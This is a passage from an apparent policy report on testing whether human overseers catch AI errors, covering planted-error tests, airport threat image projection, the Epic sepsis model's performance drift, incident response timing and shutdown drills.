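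The deployer also needs outcomes for outputs that overseers *accepted*, since every missed error is among them. It can check a random sample. Bank A accepts 9,505 answers, of which 100 are wrong, so a random sample of 500 would contain about five errors. A sample of the same size at bank B would contain about 25. Each bank can then scale up these results, and those from a sample of overrides, to estimate how many errors its officers caught and how many they missed.

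Comparing individual reviewers requires more caution because chance affects their override rates, as it does doctors' polyp rates. An officer who overrides 5% of applications in the long run could override anywhere from about four to 16 in a batch of 200, so a manager should look at the cases before drawing any conclusion.

### Why a target would fail

A manager who finds that staff override only 1% of outputs won't necessarily get more careful review by requiring 5%, a target Bank B already meets. Officers can reach it by overriding borderline cases, where nobody can prove them wrong, or by changing details that make no difference to the customer.

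A maximum override rate would fail too. An officer who has used up her overrides by the 20th of the month has to let later errors through, or get the result she wants by changing the information she enters, as Polish counsellors could. Managers can also move the rate without changing anyone's behaviour, for example by lowering it through counting thousands of trivial outputs that nobody would want to override.

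Even an honest organization would have trouble with a fixed target, because the right number of overrides changes with the tool. If the provider improved the tool so that it was wrong 1% of the time instead of 5%, bank A's override rate would fall to about 1.8% even if its officers were as careful as before. They would have to reject hundreds of correct answers to get back to 5%. A bank can still use an unusually high or low rate as a reason to examine a sample of cases, provided nobody's appraisal or bonus depends on the number.

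## Testing overseers with known errors

An organization can measure its overseers' catch rate by placing wrong AI outputs among their cases and counting how many they reject. In this *planted-error test*, the organization already knows which outputs are wrong, so it doesn't have to wait for a patient's later diagnosis or a borrower's repayments to find out. Airports test baggage screeners similarly.

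### How to run the test

Suppose the city hospital wants to know how often its radiologists notice a bleed that the head-scan tool has missed. Someone outside the department first collects old scans that the tool actually misread and for which later examinations settled the diagnosis. The set should include both subtle and obvious bleeds, and the kinds of cases the tool is known to handle poorly. It also needs scans that the tool read correctly, because a radiologist who rejected every output would catch all the planted errors.

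The hospital then has to add these scans to the normal queue without the radiologists noticing. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) did this with 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, at an urban hospital's breast-screening service. They gave the patients false names and record numbers, attached suitable histories and added the cases over nine months. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted. Each saw about eight of the planted cases, and none reported recognizing one.

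If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case, the researchers revealed that the case was planted. They also kept planted cases out of the official records. No patient was waiting for these results, so a missed cancer harmed nobody. A bank can use invented loan applicants in the same way, provided it blocks the decision before its systems pay out money or send a letter. Altering the tool's output on a live application is riskier, because a real customer suffers if the block fails.

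Before the test, the hospital has to decide what counts as catching an error. A radiologist who reports the bleed has corrected the error, even if she never looked at the tool's output. The hospital may also want to count requests for a second opinion, which would probably have protected the patient. It scores responses to the tool's correct outputs separately to get the false-override rate, and records whether anyone reported the errors to the safety team.

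After the test, radiologists should see the cases they got wrong. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW, describes an experiment on two ways of helping people oversee a biased algorithm. Explaining the algorithm helped more participants recognize the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their recognition of the bias and their decisions.

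### Threat image projection at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns and bombs, which they almost never see in real luggage. *Threat image projection* adds stored X-ray images of such items to the images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag's image again without it. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag itself.

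Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners with higher projection scores were more likely to find the real items, with roughly 1.5 times the odds for each standard deviation increase in score.

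But the screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones, so a screener who scores 90% on projections won't necessarily find 90% of real weapons. The score is more useful for comparing groups of screeners or seeing whether performance changes.

Some projections are also easy to recognize as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images and judged about a third to be flawed or implausible. For example, a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Screeners who learn to spot such images can improve their scores without getting better at finding weapons. Scores rose over the four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled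 or more familiar with the images. A hospital would have the same problem if all its planted scans came from a scanner it no longer used.

The airport's system couldn't measure false alarms properly, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. Some systems insert complete images of bags, with and without threats. These systems can measure both missed threats and false alarms, so they are a better model for testing people who oversee AI.

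Buser and colleagues still recommend covert tests alongside projections. If screeners encounter threats only as projections, they may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. Someone overseeing an AI could make a related mistake by taking an absurd output for a test and rejecting it without reporting a real fault.

### How many planted errors are enough

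Suppose the city hospital's radiologists catch 40 of 50 planted errors. Their observed catch rate is 80%, but they might have caught more or fewer of another 50. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

(h + z²/2n ± z√(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here h is the observed catch rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Planted errors caught | Observed catch rate | 95% interval |
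|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. Radiologists who miss 5% of errors have a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 planted errors (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times). So if a hospital's radiologists catch all 60, it can be about 95% confident only that they miss no more than 5% of errors. After a perfect score, dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

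Improvements are even harder to establish. If the radiologists catch 40 of 50 planted errors before a training course and 45 of 50 after it, chance could easily explain the difference. The hospital would need about 200 planted errors in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the catch rate from 80% to 90%.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the planted errors resemble the tool's real ones and that one result doesn't affect another. Testing with fifty versions of the same easy mistake would give a narrow interval around a misleading estimate.

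Judging individuals takes many more planted errors than judging a department. Buser and colleagues measured this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They accept a reliability of 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

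new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability (r) of 0.7, and reaching 0.8 took 159. By the last six months it took 324, because most screeners scored so well that their scores differed little. About 82% of screeners had not seen that many images. A radiology department could hardly plant hundreds of missed bleeds for each doctor, so it should mostly use the results to judge the department as a whole.

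### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search artificial baggage images. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people are much more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, but that rarity has no consistent effect on how well they can tell targets from everything else. In the terms used earlier for override rates, d′ stays about the same while the catch rate and the false-override rate both fall. For example, if bank A's loan officers became so reluctant that they overrode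 0.1% of correct answers instead of 1%, their catch rate would drop from 80% to about 53%. The average effect may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts.

Evans and colleagues found a similar pattern among experts. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers planted in their normal work, where about 1% of cases showed cancer, including the planted ones. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in normal work. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, but it's hard to see why they would have tried less hard with what they believed were real patients.

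A test in which half the outputs are wrong will therefore probably overstate the catch rate. A small hospital would find this hard to avoid. Suppose the district hospital takes 4,000 head scans a year and the tool misses two bleeds, or one in 2,000 scans. If the hospital planted 50 more missed bleeds in a year to get a useful estimate, its doctors would see one in about 78 scans and might become more alert than usual. It could instead plant five a year and combine its results with those of nine similar hospitals, but the combined figure would describe the group and could hide one bad department.

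The extra alertness can also help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare targets when the researchers added known targets among the images and gave feedback on them. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers planted that kind. Planting missed bleeds might therefore make radiologists better at finding missed bleeds but do little for other errors, such as a mark on the wrong part of the scan.

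A hospital that plants errors all year can measure how alert its staff are when they care for real patients. If it plants them only in the month before an inspection, it measures their alertness only for that month. The hospital should also track the false-override rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

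Most of this research is about searching images. Loan officers who rarely see a wrong recommendation could show the same reluctance, but reading a file is a different task, so a bank would need to test its own staff to find out.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Some errors are difficult to plant one at a time. If an AI system prefers a man to a similarly qualified woman, that choice may be defensible, and the discrimination becomes visible only over many choices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of this problem at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers gave human resources and banking professionals advice from AI systems they had built to be either fair or discriminatory.

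The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received 100 units of experimental money, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back to the lender. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would perform or repay well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favored men strongly and Germans less so. The "fair" models received neither.

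Next, 1,411 professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. They saw the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told those with AI which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

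The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the advice was strongest, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. The fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), shows that the applicants chosen by the bankers repaid between 107 and 110 units on average, with or without AI. Those recommended by the generic AI repaid 120, and those recommended by the fair AI 115. People with AI therefore did no better than people alone, and worse than the AI alone. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers did not check the models on a separate set of applicants.

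The advice had little influence on individual choices, but it changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favor women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the German participants' preference for Germans. The generic AI shifted choices towards men and away from Italians. The two publications differ on how far the shift towards men went. The 2024 paper reports that it produced discrimination against women, while the 2025 report finds that it reduced the overall gender gap and created a bias against women among male participants.

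How much the professionals said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. Those who used the fair AI did not rate it as fairer than the others rated the generic one. A deployer that asked its overseers whether a tool was fair could therefore easily get a reassuring answer about a discriminatory system.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who were happy to use AI to process data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and most doubtful about its ability to judge soft qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. One banker said "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". Participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

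The experiment cannot show how often staff at a real bank would follow such a tool. Participants made a few choices online for small sums, with no manager, no queue and no CV to read, and had no chance to learn over several months how good the AI was. In follow-up workshops, some objected that income was not very relevant to hiring. Participants rejected even the strongest advice about 45% of the time, far more often than the Polish job counsellors changed their tool's results. The experiment is better evidence that people can disagree with an AI system often and still absorb some of its bias.

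### Testing a whole team

A planted-error test usually shows how one person handles one case. The nuclear industry also tests whether a crew can handle a developing problem together. To get a license from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a control-room operator must pass a written examination and an operating test, part of which takes place in a simulator. Examiners introduce faults, such as a failed instrument or pump, and watch how the crew diagnoses them and responds. Licensed operators retake the operating test every year.

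The commission's guidance on new control rooms calls for a similar exercise, known as *integrated system validation*, to test the design. Operators work through normal operations and emergencies in a realistic simulator, using the planned displays, alarms and procedures. These operators had no part in designing the room. The designers decide in advance what counts as acceptable performance. They measure what happens to the simulated plant, whether the operators understood the situation, and how heavy their workload was. If a crew fails, the remedy may be a clearer alarm or a different procedure rather than more training.

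A benefits office could run a similar test with an AI tool that flags possible overpayments. It would need a training copy of its software, a few hundred invented claimants, and a normal mix of staff, including caseworkers, a supervisor, a technician and phone staff. The organizers might introduce a fault that counts some claimants' wages twice, so that the tool flags too many people who recently changed jobs. Actors would phone to complain while the caseworkers handled their usual number of cases.

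Observers would record when someone first suspected a fault, whom they told, and how many incorrect letters the office would have sent by then. They might find that three caseworkers had each corrected the same error without mentioning it, or that the phone staff had no way to tell the technical team about a sudden rise in complaints. The organizers could repeat the exercise with the supervisor absent to see whether anyone else knew what to do, but they would need a separate drill to practice the shutdown itself.

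One exercise can't show how often a team catches faults, because the team faces only one or two. The staff also expect something to go wrong, so they may notice it sooner than they would during normal work. If they still fail, the team has a serious problem.

### Requiring proof before use

Some researchers want organizations to prove that oversight works before they use an AI system. Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

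Walter proposes compulsory tests for every high-risk use. At a minimum, a test would compare the results of decisions made under human oversight with those the algorithm would have produced alone. If people failed to prevent harm or made it worse, nobody should rely on their oversight. Green would allow oversight that has evidence behind it, so the two proposals are closer than Walter suggests by citing Green among researchers who would abandon human oversight altogether.

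An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomized trials as part of the EU's conformity assessments, the checks that high-risk systems undergo before sale. It argued that nobody should use a system in its existing form if oversight could not prevent its biases. The EU did not include such trials in Article 14. A trial before sale would show that some radiologists can catch the tool's errors, but the district hospital's night doctor might still miss them, so the hospital would also need a smaller test of its own.

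The most obvious objection is that these tests take too much work. Reading 50 planted loan applications at six minutes each takes only five hours, but someone also has to find realistic errors, create the false records and make sure no decision takes effect. Deployers could share much of this work through a common library of test cases, which they would have to update regularly. Even so, a full test would be excessive for a company that rarely uses its AI tool. It could rely on a short practice session and on results from larger users of the same tool.

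A fair criticism of much of the recent evidence on AI is that people behave differently in a test. The trial of faulty ChatGPT advice in Pakistan and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands both used planted errors, but neither measured how often people catch errors in their daily work. Evans and colleagues showed that a hospital can hide test cases in its normal queue, which makes the test much less artificial. However, their study tested how radiologists read mammograms, not whether they corrected an AI tool.

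Secret tests may damage trust, especially if staff expect managers to use the results against them. The radiologists in the breast-screening study gave written consent, and airport screeners know the system monitors them. A deployer can tell staff that tests will take place without revealing which cases are planted. It should also report how much time overseers had for each case, because a low catch rate may mean the deployer needs more staff.

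Managers and staff may also try to game the test. Colleagues can warn each other about a planted case, and a manager who wants a good score can choose errors that anyone would notice. Someone outside the department should therefore choose the errors and replace them regularly, and the deployer should publish the score along with how the errors were chosen. An inspector can then compare the planted errors with errors later discovered in real cases to see whether they were equally hard to spot.

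## Detecting failures and stopping the system

A planted-error test measures whether overseers notice individual wrong outputs. Some failures can't be seen in any single output, because each one looks reasonable and only the overall pattern is wrong. A deployer has to compare many cases to find these failures, and then stop the system before more people are harmed.

### Failures that no single case reveals

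The US Veterans Health Administration uses the CAN risk score to identify patients who are likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the score for more than five million veterans a year. Among veterans with scores in the top tenth, 18.3% of those scored in 2016 were hospitalized or died, compared with 14.3% of those scored in 2020. A doctor with 50 such patients would have seen about seven hospitalized or die instead of nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the system, Kolla and colleagues estimate that the change produced 18,288 more false alarms.

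A fall like this can happen even if the model hasn't got worse. In both periods the score picked out about 48% of the veterans who later entered hospital or died, but the share of all veterans who did so dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. If fewer people fall ill and the score still flags the top tenth, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms, and this alone could account for nearly the whole fall.

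*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, points out that averages can also hide a problem that affects one group. Suppose a chain of hospitals sees 1,000 brain bleeds a year, 100 of them in patients who have recently had brain surgery. If the head-scan tool's detection rate falls from 95% to 75% in that group and stays the same for everyone else, the overall rate falls only from 95% to 93%. The chain won't see that the 20 additional missed bleeds are all in one group unless it calculates that group's rate separately.

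### What a deployer needs to see them

First, the deployer needs an inventory of its AI systems, which can be a large job to compile. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that hospitals using any AI had, on average, nine of the 16 uses listed in a survey. The inventory should also record which data each system depends on. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a routine update to health-record software that changes the definition of a variable, so that a model receives the wrong input. The technician who installs the update can warn someone only if they know the model exists.

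The deployer also needs logs of every output, including those nobody acted on. Each entry should record the software version and the later outcome, as override records already should, along with the group the person belongs to. Some outcomes are known only months later or never, so the deployer should track signs that are available immediately, such as how many people the system flags and how much of its input data is missing.

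A model's performance figure for one month is hard to interpret without a baseline. Finlayson and colleagues suggest first running the model without showing its output to clinicians. The hospital can then measure how well the model works on local patients before staff start reacting to it.

The next requirement is an alarm threshold, a result that triggers an investigation. Suppose a tool normally flags 9% of a hospital's 1,000 inpatients. This figure varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. An alarm set two standard deviations above normal, at 10.8%, would go off by chance in about 2.3% of checks, and one set at three standard deviations, or 11.7%, in about 0.1%. If the hospital checks nine tools every week on five measures each, the lower threshold would cause about 53 false alarms a year and the higher one about three. But a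 slow decline would take longer to reach the higher threshold. Real figures often vary more than this formula predicts, so the hospital should test its threshold on past data.

Finally, a named person has to receive the alarm and have the authority to act on it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes an interview question that asks people who deploy AI how they know when to roll back a model. A convincing answer would give a numerical threshold and name the person who acts when it is crossed. Without these, the deployer depends on someone looking at the right moment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the usual checks as manual, sporadic and based on averages, and warns that serious harm may occur before clinicians detect a decline.

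### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening, organ-damaging reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to about half of US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular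 sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations (6,971) but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). It caught the other 843, so only about 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis. Doctors gave most of these sepsis patients antibiotics in time. The model flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged hospitalizations.

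Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But a higher threshold would have missed even more patients, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The disagreement over what counts as sepsis is harder to settle. One of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

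The timing of the predictions also matters. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, in which the model looked accurate if the researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Clinicians already suspected sepsis by then, and the model's first version used antibiotics as an input. A hospital that counts these late predictions is partly measuring how well its doctors recognize sepsis.

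Each hospital also needs its own evaluation, because it can't rely on another hospital's results. Outside tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, as the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports.

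### Michigan switches off the alerts

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts. COVID-19 had changed its mix of patients, and nurses were reporting too many alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, describe this as a case of *dataset shift*, in which a model performs poorly because the data it receives differ from the data its developers used. Many patients now had fevers caused by a virus, which changed how strongly a fever indicated bacterial sepsis.

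Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and other hospitals before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. In the eight weeks before that case, the sepsis model flagged 9% or 10% of patients a day. Over the three weeks after the week of the first case, the figure rose to 11%, then 15%, then 21%. By the third week, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before the first case but 43% more alerts.

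Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. A hospital that matched the 24-hospital average and had set an alarm at 11.7% would have triggered it about two weeks after the first case. It could have started investigating at least a week before Michigan's pause, without waiting for nurses to complain.

Such an alarm would not have shown whether the alerts were wrong, because an alert count doesn't measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But staff had to respond to many more alerts with procedures designed for bacterial sepsis, which was a good reason to pause the alerts before anyone knew whether they were correct.

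Nurses could notice the large number of alerts because the alerts interrupted their work. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, which was hard for them to notice because a missed case produces no alert. This failure was already present in 2018 and 2019, and measuring it took a study of thousands of hospitalizations.

### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, but hospitals can train the second on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the first version at every site.

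All four sites used the first version for live alerts until they replaced it, so Michigan must have turned its alerts back on after April 2020. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still had the old one.

The new version also needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would catch fewer cases. Even with locally chosen settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

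The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out people who developed sepsis during that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there in advance.

An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya in 2026 that the company advises customers to validate and customize such models locally. This advice is sensible but leaves much of the work to hospitals. The four-site study can't replace continuing checks, because the researchers collected their data right after each site introduced the model. The researchers also did not test whether the model reduced deaths.

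### When alerts change the outcomes

A model in use is also hard for a hospital to monitor because staff act on its alerts. Suppose the model correctly flags 100 patients who are about to deteriorate, and early treatment prevents this in 40 of them. The records will show 60 correct alerts and 40 apparent false alarms. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows with simulations that a model can appear to get worse as it prevents more harm. A hospital that looked only at the figures might switch off a useful tool.

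Sepsis alerts can also push the figures the other way. Some definitions count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient may then be recorded as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues raised this possibility in their 2026 study but found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

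The cleanest solution is to hide the model's output for randomly chosen patients and compare the results, but that may deprive those patients of useful warnings. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating what would have happened without treatment. Their method worked in simulations, but it needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works and makes assumptions that a hospital can't fully test. A simpler check is to follow the patients the model did not flag. If staff react only to alerts, the model has not changed these patients' treatment, so the share who deteriorate is a fair measure of what it misses.

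### How many hospitals check their models

Most evidence on local evaluation in US hospitals comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed answers from 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked them for accuracy with their own data and 44% had checked for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Hospitals were more likely to check models locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). A small hospital that buys a model built for different patients is less likely to check it, even though it has more reason to.

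The next year's figures were better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a brief from ONC, the US government's health-technology office, reports what share of hospitals using predictive AI checked all or most of their models.

| Check, for all or most models | 2023 | 2024 | Independent hospitals, 2024 | Hospitals in larger systems, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
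| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 41% | 76% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | About 58% | 38% | 62% |

ONC's 2023 accuracy figure is slightly higher than Nong's. Independent hospitals did not see the improvement. Their rate for accuracy was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024.

In 2024, 79% of hospitals reported monitoring at least a few of their models, 18% answered "don't know", and hardly any said they never monitored them. The respondents were supposed to be the people who knew most about their hospital's health technology. If they didn't know whether anyone monitored the models, they were probably not getting regular results.

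Responsibility may also be unclear. About three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group or person as accountable for evaluating models, such as a committee, department heads and a senior executive. Sharing responsibility can bring in useful expertise, but each person may assume that someone else is watching the alarms.

The survey has other limits. About half of hospitals responded in 2024, and nobody checked their answers against records. A hospital could report that it tests for accuracy based on one test from years ago, and the answers don't show whether it changed anything after a bad result.

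Hospitals had much more AI to check by 2025. In that year's survey wave, Richwine and colleagues found that 81% of hospitals used AI and 77% used generative AI (which produces new text or other content), up from 32% the year before. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Their analysis covers adoption but not local evaluation, so we can't tell from it whether checks kept pace. Checking draft notes would also require different methods, because there is no single correct version to compare them with.

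### Timing an incident

Once an AI system starts to fail, a deployer can measure its own response in five intervals. The third, *time to halt*, runs from the decision to stop the system until the system no longer affects decisions.

Suppose the bank described earlier decides 600 loan applications a day, or 60 an hour between 08:00 and 18:00. On Monday morning, a software update makes the bank's scoring tool treat self-employed applicants' monthly income as their annual income. One applicant in five is self-employed. The tool wrongly refuses a quarter of these applicants, or three people an hour, and the loan officers accept every refusal.

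On Thursday at noon, someone in the complaints team notices the pattern. The head of lending is in meetings and doesn't decide to stop the tool until 17:00. A technician switches it off ten minutes later, but officers continue to use scores already in their queue until 09:00 on Friday. The bank needs ten loan officers to check every application by hand, but has only four until the other six arrive on Tuesday morning.

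| Interval | Working hours | Applications | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to detection | 34 | 2,040 decided | 102 |
| Detection to decision | 5 | 300 decided | 15 |
| Decision to halt | 2 | 120 decided | 6 |
| Halt to safe manual working | 19 | 1,140 received, 684 left waiting | 0 |
| Finding and correcting past cases | 49 hours of review | 492 to re-examine | 123 to correct |

The old scores affected decisions for two working hours, but the bank might report a time to halt of ten minutes, because that is how long the technician took. The detection interval accounted for 102 of the 123 wrong refusals. Halving it would have spared 51 people, compared with three for halving the time to halt.

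As in the earlier workload calculation, each officer has six productive hours a day and needs six minutes per application. The four original officers can therefore decide 240 applications a day, or 24 for each hour the bank is open. Because 60 arrive each hour, a queue builds up. Ten officers can keep up with new applications but can't clear the 684 already waiting. The bank needs overtime or more staff to clear the backlog, even though it has stopped making the original error.

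Good logs shorten the last interval. If they record the software version and each applicant's employment status, the bank can pick out the 492 self-employed applicants and review their applications in about 49 hours. Without those details, it would have to reopen all 2,460 applications, which would take 246 hours. The bank also has to contact the 123 people it wrongly refused, some of whom may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere.

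An assessor should ask how the deployer defines the start and end of each interval. The start of a failure often becomes clear only later, and "detection" could mean the first employee's suspicion or the first official report. A deployer that measures from the official report can hide days in which staff knew about the problem but had nobody to tell. In the EU, a deployer's legal duties to suspend a system and report incidents also depend on what it has noticed.

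### What ISACA's poll can show

Many organizations may not know how long they would take to stop an AI system. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, polled more than 3,400 professionals for its *AI Pulse Poll*. Asked how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know, 32% thought it would take no more than an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. In results published later, ISACA reported that only 12% had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

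If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of respondents expected to halt a system within an hour even though their organization had no regularly tested process. Their answer is an estimate. It may be right, especially if the system is simple, but the bank example shows that old outputs can stay in use after a quick technical shutdown.

The poll is weak evidence about how common the problem is. People chose whether to answer, and the people a professional association can reach are not a random sample of organizations. Several respondents could work for the same large company. Someone who answered "don't know" may have a colleague in a different job who does know. ISACA also sells courses and credentials in AI security and audit, so it benefits from attention to these gaps.

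Still, the respondents work in the fields that organizations rely on to control technology. If many of them don't know how to stop an AI system, or how long it takes, an assessor has good reason to ask for a record of a shutdown drill.

### A shutdown drill

The city hospital could run a drill for its head-scan tool, using old scans and a training copy of its software. An organizer announces that the tool has begun to miss bleeds and starts a timer. Staff have to work out who can order a shutdown, reach that person, switch the tool off and tell everyone who uses it. The hospital should repeat the drill at night or on a weekend, when the person with the authority may be asleep and the technician may work for an outside company.

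Observers record when each step happens and then look for places where the tool still has an effect. Its old scores may still determine the order of the radiologists' worklist, or another program may have copied its results into patients' records. Observers stop measuring the time to halt only when these effects are also gone.

The next part of the drill tests manual work. Radiologists read a normal number of scans without the tool, and the hospital measures how many bleeds they find and how long urgent patients wait. It needs both measures because staff who have lost some skill may read quickly but miss more, while others may read accurately but fall hours behind. A hospital that can't work safely without the tool can't realistically stop using it. Wong and colleagues found a sign of this dependence in their 2026 study. They would have preferred to run both sepsis models silently, but the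 hospitals relied on them for patient care.

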